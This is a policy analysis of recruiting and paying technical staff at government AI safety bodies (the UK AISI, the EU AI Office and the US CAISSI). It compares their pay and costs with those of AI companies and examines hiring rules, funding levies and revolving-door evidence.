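Company accounts give the best evidence for 2026, because Anthropic had to publish its staff costs before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company spent $107,000 per worker each month from July to September. Equity made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion, according to *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (IT之家, 2026), a news report on the same filing. The other $0.6 billion covered wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

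That comes to about $1.29 million per person when scaled up to a year and divided among Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Roughly $830,000 of it is equity and $450,000 is everything else. These are costs to the employer, so a worker receives somewhat less than $450,000 in cash.

OpenAI's British accounts offer a closer comparison for AISI, since both employers recruit in London. In 2025 the company's 110 employees there received £87 million in wages and £168 million in equity, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Guardian. That averages £791,000 in wages and £1.53 million in equity per person. The average total more than doubled in a year, from £1.1 million to £2.3 million.

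OpenAI's pay is also high outside London. Its roughly 4,000 employees worldwide received an average of $1.5 million each in equity alone in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). These awards are unusually generous even for a technology company. They equalled 46.2% of OpenAI's annual revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

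Equity can end up worth far more than its recorded cost, because companies generally value shares in their accounts as of the date they award them. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average Anthropic employee's expected wealth after the IPO at more than $40 million, with at least 400 early hires holding $100 million or more. The largest holdings pull that average up. Even so, someone at the top of CAISSI's pay range would need about 200 years to earn $40 million before tax. Equity also makes people expensive to recruit, because shares usually vest over several years and employees who leave early give up their unvested shares.

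### The ratios

The next table compares the midpoint of each advertised government pay range with pay for the best available counterpart. The counterpart is Anthropic for the EU AI Office and CAISSI, and OpenAI's London staff for AISI.

| Public body | Midpoint of its range | Counterpart's pay | Ratio, with equity | Ratio, without equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | £60,700 | £59,450 (Porton Down safety manager) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
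| CAISSI | $159,500 | $1.29 million | 8 | 2.8 |
| EU AI Office | $87,500 | $1.29 million | 15 | 5.2 |
| AISI | £105,000 | £2.32 million | 22 | 7.5 |

These ratios are rough. The companies' averages include salespeople and administrators, who probably earn less than researchers, so the gap for an AI researcher could be wider. OpenAI's London office, for example, has sales, marketing and government affairs teams as well as researchers. But a few very large awards can also raise the average far above a typical package. The EU ratio leaves out the Office's tax advantage, and compares pay in Brussels with pay at a company based in San Francisco.

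A US estimate that does not depend on company averages is similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive total pay of twice the cap that applies to most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The proposal does not state the cap, but if it is close to the top of CAISSI's range, a new PhD would receive about $390,000 and a senior researcher nearly $1 million.

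The ratio without equity better indicates what a government would have to offer. Shares can lose value, and many people would trade a dollar of stock for less than a dollar of guaranteed salary. An inspectorate also cannot offer equity, least of all in the companies it examines. A salary of $450,000 would match Anthropic's average spending per employee on everything except shares, and might attract people who are tired of the industry or who care more about the work than about becoming rich.

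There is some evidence that some machine learning experts will accept much lower pay. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries so that they could choose their own research and publish it. AISI offers similar attractions, including early access to unreleased models and freedom to publish. It employed about 90 technical staff by August 2025 without paying anyone on its advertised scale more than £145,000. A government body can therefore recruit at well below the market rate, but only from the minority willing to accept lower pay.

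### How scarce are the people?

NIST filled its February 2026 posts at CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) under a legal authority reserved for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates". Applicants did not need a doctorate, but they did need a year of specialised experience, such as technical AI research or building software systems, and could not substitute education for it. HSE can be more selective about formal qualifications.

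The shortage is worst among people who have trained very large models. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese job market, a headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A recruiter at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. Both figures are informal estimates from recruiters, but they are similar.

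According to the article, higher pay has not quickly produced more such people because the skill comes from running experiments on thousands of chips, and few companies own enough of them. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a company lets very few employees direct one. Outsiders can read the published papers but will miss most of what went wrong during the research. Meanwhile, employers bid against each other. An ordinary researcher at a large Chinese technology company now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (about $300,000), up from 1 million the year before.

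Most tasks in an AI inspection involve testing finished models, reading safety documents or checking computer security, so not every inspector needs to have led a training run. Many more people can do these tasks. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and that universities and nonprofits have others. These researchers are probably the right pool to count, but the pool is still small. If the three companies had 500 of them in total, an inspectorate that hired 50 of those would take one in ten.

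The EU's AI Office has fewer candidates to choose from because it can hire only EU citizens. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that many of them have moved to the United States for higher pay or to cities such as London and Paris.

Relevant experience is more widespread in microbiology than in machine learning. Universities, hospitals and public agencies all train people in high-containment work, and a regulator can recruit from any of them, whereas only a handful of developers can train people on a frontier model before its release. The two divisions at Porton Down have about 300 staff, and Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories in 2017. If each laboratory had trained only five scientists, more than 2,000 people would have worked at containment level 3 or 4, for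 a unit that had 11 inspectors in 2012. The figure of five is only illustrative, and some of these scientists would not want to be inspectors.

Low government pay shrinks an already small pool of candidates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a new AI PhD who joins the federal government often earns at most half of what a company would pay, and the gap widens with seniority. Governments may therefore find it easier to recruit people early in their careers than experienced researchers who would notice what a company had left out of a safety report.

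### What 50 inspectors would cost

If a government hired 50 inspectors at industry pay, about as many as the CDC unit had posts for in 2017, the cost would depend heavily on whether it tried to replace their equity. The last column compares the annual wage bill with Anthropic's revenue, which was reported as $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

| Basis for pay | Per inspector | 50 inspectors, per year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
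|---|---|---|---|
| Top of CAISSI's range | $197,200 | $9.9 million | 0.01% |
| Anthropic's average, without equity | $450,000 | $23 million | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's average, with equity | $1.29 million | $64 million | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's London average, with equity | about $3.1 million | $154 million | 0.2% |

On the third basis, one company would take between eight and nine hours to earn the annual wages of all 50 inspectors. The wage bill would be equivalent to Anthropic adding 50 people to a workforce of 5,300. Matching the company's pay, excluding equity, would cost about $23 million, slightly more than the CDC unit's entire 2016 budget before adjusting for inflation.

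An inspectorate would also need managers, lawyers, offices and computing power. The Federation of American Scientists expects experiments on existing models to need millions of dollars of computing a year, depending on team size. Even if these costs doubled the $64 million, the total would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue.

The figures could go out of date quickly. Paying 50 inspectors OpenAI's London average would have cost £55 million at 2024 rates and £116 million at 2025 rates. A government that promised to match market pay would be letting the developers set its wage bill.

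### Could developers pay for their own inspection?

Other regulated industries already pay part of the cost of their regulators. Under a 1992 law, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration charges drug manufacturers fees that help pay for its reviewers. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at the third-quarter rate, enough to employ 50 inspectors at the company's average pay. If OpenAI, Google and others also contributed, the levy rate could be lower or the inspectorate larger.

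Revenue is a better basis for the levy than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Sacra, which compiles financial data on private firms, so a tax on profits might have raised nothing. Paying a quarter of the $64 million wage bill would have increased that loss by less than 3%. A flat fee would be harder on young companies than a percentage of revenue, which would have taken little from Anthropic in 2023 and much more now. The company's staff costs were more than double its revenue in 2023, but only about 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

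How the fee is set and collected affects the inspectors' independence. If a developer can negotiate what it pays or take its business elsewhere, the inspectors have a reason to keep it happy. A levy set by law and collected whatever the inspectors find gives the developer much less influence, but it needs legislation. The EU AI Office would be the most natural place to try a levy because it already has a law to enforce, though the EU would have to agree to charge developers and to change its pay scales.

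A levy alone does not change pay scales. CAISSI could receive $68 million from developers and still be unable to offer anyone $450,000. The Federation of American Scientists proposes getting round this with a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for a government department. Such centres, which include NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, can recruit from the same pool as industry without following civil service pay rules.

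The proposed budgets would not hire many people at frontier rates, though. The smaller version would have dozens of researchers and support staff, for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for the larger version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per person including overheads. That is less than the top salary at CAISSI. A centre exempt from the federal pay cap can pay a few people very well, but paying everyone at market rates would require a much larger budget per head. Recent centres have also taken about 18 months to set up.

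### Are hundreds of specialists unaffordable?

The Institute for Law & AI prefers that the US government bring in the experts it would need in a national security crisis temporarily. It argues that keeping hundreds of them on competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive for federal budgets" and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. If the argument is right, it also limits what a large permanent inspectorate could pay.

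Paying 300 specialists Anthropic's average would cost about $386 million a year with equity and $136 million without it. Either sum is large for the kind of body that would employ them. AISI began with £100 million and the EU AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures reported by Transformer. A department paying out of its ordinary budget could reasonably decide it had better uses for the money, since $386 million would fund the Software Engineering Institute three times over.

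The same $386 million is less than 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so "prohibitively expensive" is a fair description if taxpayers fund the salaries from existing budgets, but not if developers do. The size of the inspectorate also matters. An inspectorate of 50 people would cost a sixth as much, and it could reserve the highest salaries for the few skills it cannot get for less.

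The objection about pay ceilings is harder to answer, because only a rule change or a body outside the civil service can get around them. The Institute also argues that AI moves so fast that people working at the frontier, most of them outside government, usually have the most current expertise. Higher salaries could persuade some of them to become inspectors, but their knowledge would start to go out of date once they left their jobs.

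## How have government AI bodies recruited technical staff so far?

AISI has recruited more technical specialists than its European and American counterparts. It had more than 100 in 2026, while the EU AI Office had just over 40 people in its AI safety unit, and CAISSI's budget would cover perhaps 20 to 35 staff of any kind. CAISSI's salaries are close to AISI's, so pay cannot fully explain the gap. The three bodies also hire under very different rules and offer different working conditions.

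### AISI and class approvals

British law requires the civil service to make most appointments on merit, after a fair and open competition. A department advertises the post, assesses all the applicants and appoints the best one. This takes time; when HSE sought a molecular biologist in September 2024, it planned interviews for early November.

AISI's candidates were used to much faster hiring. People in their field normally start a job within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI told the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, about the problem in 2024. A candidate who applies to a company and to a slower government body on the same day could get the company's offer weeks before the government interview, and would then have to turn it down for the chance of a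 job that pays much less.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argued that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of posts of a particular type for a fixed period without open competition.

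The Commission's approvals limit the kinds of role that AISI can fill this way and require both technical and behavioural interviews. AISI must report on how it uses the approvals, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior grades. Once AISI had shown that it was keeping to the conditions, the Commission raised the number of exceptions allowed. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

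Open competition protects the public against favouritism, which is a risk when a body hires from a small professional circle. The interviews and reporting provide some of that protection by checking that a recruit is competent, but they cannot show whether someone better would have applied if AISI had advertised the job.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests its candidates thoroughly. Its *Careers* page describes a CV and short statement, one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. These three to six assessments and interviews would be hard to fit into a week. The Commission doesn't say how long AISI's hiring now takes or how many of its staff came through class approvals. AISI also advertises technical posts publicly, so the approvals are only one of its hiring routes. The evidence that they helped consists mainly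 of statements by the two organisations that designed them.

In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser at AISI, lists class approvals among the flexibilities that helped it attract specialists. He also describes problems with ordinary civil service practices. Name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare skills, perhaps because reviewers can't look up a researcher's papers without a name. Rigid promotion rules frustrate people after they join.

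Nationality is less of an obstacle at AISI than at the other two bodies. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, whereas its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service requirements. Security clearance is a greater obstacle, because the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who moved from California in 2024 might have to wait until 2034 to see the most sensitive intelligence about the risks they study. Wallich notes that such rules can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

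### AISI's growth and its departures

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Its *About* page, written before its leadership changed in September 2026, lists more than 100 technical staff. AISI therefore added perhaps 10 or 20 technical staff, net of departures, in the year after August 2025, compared with about 90 in its first two years. It describes itself as "scaling quickly", but its careers page listed no open technical roles in November 2026. AISI may have reached the size it wants, or it may be between hiring rounds.

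Most of AISI's money goes to things other than salaries. At the midpoint of its pay scale, 100 technical staff would earn £10.5 million a year in total, about a sixth of its annual funding of £66 million. The rest has to cover more than 100 other staff, grants to outside researchers and other costs. Technical staff also have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

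Several senior people left full-time roles at AISI in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, an essay on his personal site. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Both planned to keep advising AISI, and Leung became its vice-chair. AISI also had an interim director for at least part of the year. That is a lot of senior turnover for a three-year-old organisation, though neither Irving nor Leung gave dissatisfaction with the work as a reason.

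### Contract agents at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is hiring its enforcement specialists as contract agents, who are temporary employees of the European Commission. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six. New recruits have little job security, and even very good ones must eventually leave or find another kind of post. A six-year limit may do less harm in AI than in microbiology, because AI knowledge goes out of date faster. But an investigator who has spent six years learning how companies respond to questions is hard to replace.

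Applicants must be EU citizens, have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and have completed any compulsory military service. They must also pass the CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice exam that the EU's personnel selection office runs for contract staff.

Under the European Commission's 2026 recruitment call, candidates register in the selection office's database and fill in a separate form to express interest in the AI Office. The Commission stores the forms and searches them each time a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to take the test, attend an interview or both, but neither invitation commits it to making an offer. The deadline for the forms was 8 September 2026 and the posts are for 2027, so a successful candidate would wait almost four months at the least, and some could wait more than a year.

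Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Transformer in 2025 that the Office's hiring process took several months and that some candidates had accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Office also faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, the staffing consultant, doubted that any rule requires this and thought it was more an unspoken preference. The pressure still makes it slower to choose candidates from a pool that the citizenship rule has already reduced.

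The Office has nevertheless grown. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. By the middle of 2026 it had just over 140, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández's report on a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The Office had therefore gained about 15 people instead of the planned 35, and had taken at least three months longer than planned. Some of the shortfall may be due to departures.

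More than 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, and Virkkunen added that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other units also employ AI specialists, but the safety unit is the part of the Office that most resembles an inspectorate for frontier developers, and it is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. The Office as a whole has more than 100 responsibilities under the AI Act and related policy, many of which do not involve frontier models.

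The Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts during 2027, all for enforcing the AI Act. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the Office will have about 180 staff. Not all of the 40 posts are for technologists, and they depend on a budget that the EU had not yet agreed when the Commission published the call. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

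Two of the Office's most senior technical posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were empty in autumn 2025. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. It is unclear whether the Commission has since filled either post. In her answer, as Pisonero Hernández reported it, Virkkunen gave the size of the safety unit but did not mention who was leading it.

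### Direct hire and a troubled year at CAISSI

In the United States, direct-hire authority lets a federal agency quickly fill types of job for which there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency can appoint any qualified applicant without scoring and ranking the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. NIST used a shortage authority of this kind for its February 2026 posts at CAISI. Direct hire serves roughly the same purpose as a class approval at AISI, but the agency must still announce the vacancy publicly, and the rule that federal employees must be US citizens generally still applies.

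The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants to go further. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) attributes the federal government's difficulty in recruiting AI experts to burdensome hiring processes, uncompetitive pay and low-prestige jobs. The institute recommends wider use of the "excepted service", federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules, and a reserve of technologists who could help the government while keeping their industry careers.

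CAISI had a reasonable plan for recruitment at the end of 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published that December, invited software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts and biologists to take part through several routes, including federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements. It offered a choice of offices in San Francisco and Washington. The government's AI Action Plan had given the centre 17 tasks. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

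The centre then lost two directors in four months. The administration hired the first in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

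By November, CAISI still had no permanent leader, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that called it "tiny" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that politicians could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

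Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published the previous month, fits this account. It relays a story by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Both stories rely on unnamed officials, but they agree that CAISSI's senior staff now answer at least partly to the White House.

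The claim about publishing needs qualifying. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, members of Congress were still asking about the missing reports.

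However, CAISSI is still publishing. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, as well as guidance on handling incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. Some of these documents may have appeared after the Associated Press story. Together with Budd's letter, they suggest that the restriction applies mainly to test results for leading American models, which are the results that matter most for inspection.

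### What would it cost to staff CAISSI properly?

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the centre's 2026 resources at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that covers two years. It estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A limited version, which would run basic evaluations and have little capacity to work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million.

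IFP built its estimate from the centre's tasks, after speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing staffing at bodies such as AISI. It grouped the tasks into four kinds of work:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running evaluations and tracking progress in AI | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
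| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| **Total for the four** | **$52.0 million** |

Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing power bring the total to $84 million. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000 per post, including benefits and the agency's running costs. If the $52 million is all for staff, it would pay for about 150 people.

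Under the same assumptions, CAISI could afford about 22 people on $10 million or about 33 on $15 million, after IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. Its actual headcount may differ, but if these estimates are roughly right, moving three senior officials to the White House would remove around a tenth of the staff.

The $84 million looks plausible because it is close to the £66 million (about $88 million) that Britain spends on AISI. IFP points out that the US government would have to spend $850 million to match AISI's share of the national budget, but there is no strong reason to scale the budget that way, because testing a model costs the same whatever the size of the country.

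If anything, the estimate is too low. IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who built them can move to other work. But models outgrow tests quickly, which would probably keep the engineers busy building new ones. IFP also assumes salaries at about the top of the normal federal scale. It accepts that senior researchers would cost more, but matching what Anthropic spends per employee, even without equity, would roughly double the salary bill.

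The government could find the money if it wanted to. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the centre, almost exactly the cost of the limited version, although officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how quickly AI's hacking ability was advancing. IFP notes that NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion and can redirect much of it. IFP also suggests a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships for new talent. This could help with recruitment, but CAISSI would take money from companies whose models it tests, without the protection of a compulsory levy.

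### What explains the differences besides pay?

The table compares the conditions that a technical recruit would have found at each body in 2026.

| | AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main special hiring route | Class approvals | One-year contracts, up to six years in total | Direct hire |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost all nationalities | EU citizens | Generally US citizens |
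| Staff | More than 100 technical, about 250 in all in 2025 | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | Budget for roughly 22 to 33 |
| Offices | London, with other British cities possible | Brussels | San Francisco and Washington |
| Power over developers | None | Since August 2026 | None |

**Mission.** *Why I joined AISI*, Irving's account of his move from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed evidence on why a senior researcher would take a government job. Irving gives two main reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He was also relieved to leave work that improved safety but might speed up AI development.

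One enthusiastic essay on an employer's website cannot show how common these motives are. They would apply equally to the AI Office, which has attracted some well-regarded researchers to its safety unit, but less clearly to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration changed the center's emphasis from safety to standards and innovation in 2025, when it renamed what had been the US AI Safety Institute. The center's duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Some engineers will like that mission, but they are probably not the people who would give up most of their pay to work on safety.

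**Access to models and computing power.** AISI offers its researchers leading models before their release and plenty of computing power to study them. CAISI also tests models before release, through voluntary agreements. The AI Office was in the weakest position because it could not demand access to a model before August 2026. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, while AISI was already publishing test results. Evaluators who wanted to work on the newest models would have had good reason to choose AISI over the AI Office.

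Companies can still offer more than any of the three. Irving originally believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, because developers had the access and scale. After two years at AISI he called that "a bad take", because companies pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies and outsiders can try others. But he still thinks some work is easiest inside a company, such as research that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models.

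**Freedom to publish.** Researchers build their reputations on published work, and those reputations get them their next jobs, which matters even more to people on fixed-term contracts. AISI advertises opportunities to publish, and its results on Mythos drew attention well beyond the British government. At CAISSI, an evaluator may now spend months testing an American model and be unable to show the work to anyone outside. Most of the current staff joined before this restriction, so it may affect who stays more than it affected who applied.

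**Location.** Several leading AI companies have offices in London, so researchers can switch between them and AISI without moving house. Few AI companies are in Brussels, and, as Siddhi Pal observed, many European experts prefer London or Paris. But location does not explain CAISI's difficulties, because CAISI has an office in San Francisco, closer to the leading developers than London or Brussels. Location may explain some departures from AISI. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit research organisation there.

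CAISSI differs most from AISI in its political stability. Both have changed their names and lost leaders, and both describe themselves as startups inside government. But AISI has kept its funding and its technical mission under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. It has "long-term resourcing commitments", and its departing leaders stayed on as advisers. At CAISSI, the administration dismissed a director within days, restricted what the centre could publish and changed whom its senior staff reported to, all in about six months. In June an executive order also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency the job of developing classified tests of AI's hacking abilities, which could move some of the most interesting work out of CAISSI. By the autumn, a researcher who had joined in February to test cyber capabilities would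 have had reason to wonder whether it was still the job they had accepted.

Stability and the freedom to do things differently seem to reinforce each other. Irving found that AISI met less friction from the rest of government as it produced results, because success earned it more of that freedom. The Civil Service Commission similarly calls the expansion of class approvals "earned autonomy". CAISSI was in the opposite position in 2026, since a body that cannot publish its results finds it harder to show that it deserves more staff.

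Instability explains CAISI's hiring problems better than the EU AI Office's. The AI Office has a permanent law to enforce and has had no comparable upheaval, yet it missed its hiring target. Its difficulties come mostly from slow procedures, the citizenship rule and pay, all of which the EU controls.

### Does AISI hire well because it has no power to compel?

AISI has the most technical staff and cannot compel developers to do anything. If its lack of power helps it recruit, giving it HSE's powers could make it harder to hire the people who would use them.

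Not being a regulator has plausibly helped AISI recruit. Many researchers would rather design experiments than prepare cases against companies, and Uuk suggested to Transformer that AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models because many of them are outside any "regulatory environment". A regulator also needs lawyers, formal procedures and strict rules on conflicts of interest, which take up time and can put off people who own shares in developers or hope to work for one. AISI also did not have to wait for a law, and started work in 2023, whereas the EU established its AI Office in 2024, the year the AI Act was passed.

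CAISSI also has no power to compel, and it offers similar pay and similar access to unreleased models, yet it is much smaller than the AI Office. Being a voluntary body is therefore not enough to attract staff. HSE has strong enforcement powers and still recruits scientists with doctorates, which shows that scientists will accept enforcement work. However, HSE faces a much smaller pay gap, so its example doesn't show that machine learning researchers would give up much higher pay to do such work.

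The timing also weighs against a causal link, since most of the AI Office's recruits to date joined before its main enforcement powers took effect. The citizenship requirement and the entry test, which slowed their recruitment, have little to do with enforcement. The Commission applies both to contract agents in general, including those who never investigate anyone. In principle, the EU could let the AI Office hire as fast as AISI does without reducing its powers.

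Legal powers might help with recruitment. Since August, the AI Office has been able to offer evaluators access to models without relying on a company's goodwill, and a chance to see their findings lead to an order or a fine. But companies may volunteer less information to a body that can punish them, and AISI's staff value their close working relationships with companies.

Three bodies are too few to settle the question, and they differ in too many other ways. On this evidence, AISI's lack of power had little to do with its recruiting, except that AISI got a head start by not waiting for legislation. The Commission's 2027 recruitment will be a better test because it is the first large round since the AI Office gained its powers. If good candidates apply and then drop out during the long wait, the procedure is the problem. If few evaluators apply at all, the enforcement work may be part of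 the reason, though low pay and the citizenship rule would have the same effect.

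## Does staff movement between regulator and regulated weaken inspection?

Government AI bodies recruit many of their specialists from the companies they examine, and some of those specialists will later want to go back. Movement in either direction, known as the revolving door, can weaken inspection. American patent examiners, for example, were more lenient towards law firms that later hired them. But studies of financial regulators are more reassuring, and an AI inspectorate that cut itself off from developers would lose people it could hardly replace.

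### Two accounts of the revolving door

The pessimistic account is called regulatory capture. An inspector on a public salary expects to leave within a few years, most likely to work for one of the organisations they inspect. Managers there read the inspector's reports, so the inspector avoids annoying them by giving them the benefit of the doubt on borderline faults. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, point out that tacit understandings or social norms would have the same effect as an explicit deal to trade leniency for a job.

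In the optimistic account, by contrast, employers want thorough inspectors. A company might hire a former inspector to find its faults before the regulator does, or to argue its case when the regulator finds them first. An inspector who misses faults is little use for either job, so inspectors who want to be hired have a reason to be thorough. Recruits from industry should also make better inspectors, because they know which shortcuts people take and which records tend to be out of date.

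The two accounts predict different inspection findings:

| | Capture | Showing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's findings at a future employer, before the move | Fewer or milder than the same inspector's findings elsewhere | As many as elsewhere, or more |
| Next inspector's findings at that site, after the move | Old faults that the first inspector let pass | Few old faults |
| Years when companies hire heavily | More leniency | More rigour |
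| Industry recruit inspecting a former employer | Milder, out of loyalty or a wish to return | More faults, because the recruit knows where to look |

Counting findings before and after someone changes jobs cannot show whether the move weakened inspection. If a laboratory hires a former inspector and then passes its next inspection easily, the new employee may have fixed the faults or taught colleagues how to hide them. An inspector might also be strict in general but lenient with one company. It is more useful to compare one inspector's findings across several sites, or to send a second inspector to the same site.

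### Pathogen laboratories

Staff routinely move from laboratories into the inspectorate, and HSE in effect requires this. There is much less evidence about inspectors who leave. The American audits of 2017 covered vacancies and workload but did not track inspectors who took jobs at laboratories or consultancies. HSE's job adverts cover only arrivals, and the evidence on Canada's inspectors covers how often they visit, so none of these sources can test either account.

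Inspectors probably have little temptation to go easy on a lab in the hope of a job there, because HSE pays about as much as Porton Down pays the safety manager who prepares for HSE's visits. American inspectors also work in teams of at least two, so one who wanted to overlook a fault would need a colleague who missed it or kept quiet.

An inspector's leniency toward a future employer would be hard to detect because CDC's inspectors already differ in how they apply the rules.

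### Patent examiners

The best evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much it should cover. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file patent applications. After two years, an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, including incentive pay, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly do so without close review.

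Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million patent applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the examiners who handled them and to the firms those examiners later joined. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. They also compared each examiner's decisions on a future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on everyone else's, in case examiners who leave are more generous to all applicants.

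Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. On the lower estimate, an examiner who would grant 67 of 100 applications from other firms would grant about 76 of 100 from a future employer. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often.

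The sample of a million applications makes this result look more precise than it is. Only about 170 of them appear to have gone to an examiner whom the filing firm later hired, judging by how many cases drop out when the hiring firms are excluded. With the strictest controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small or very large.

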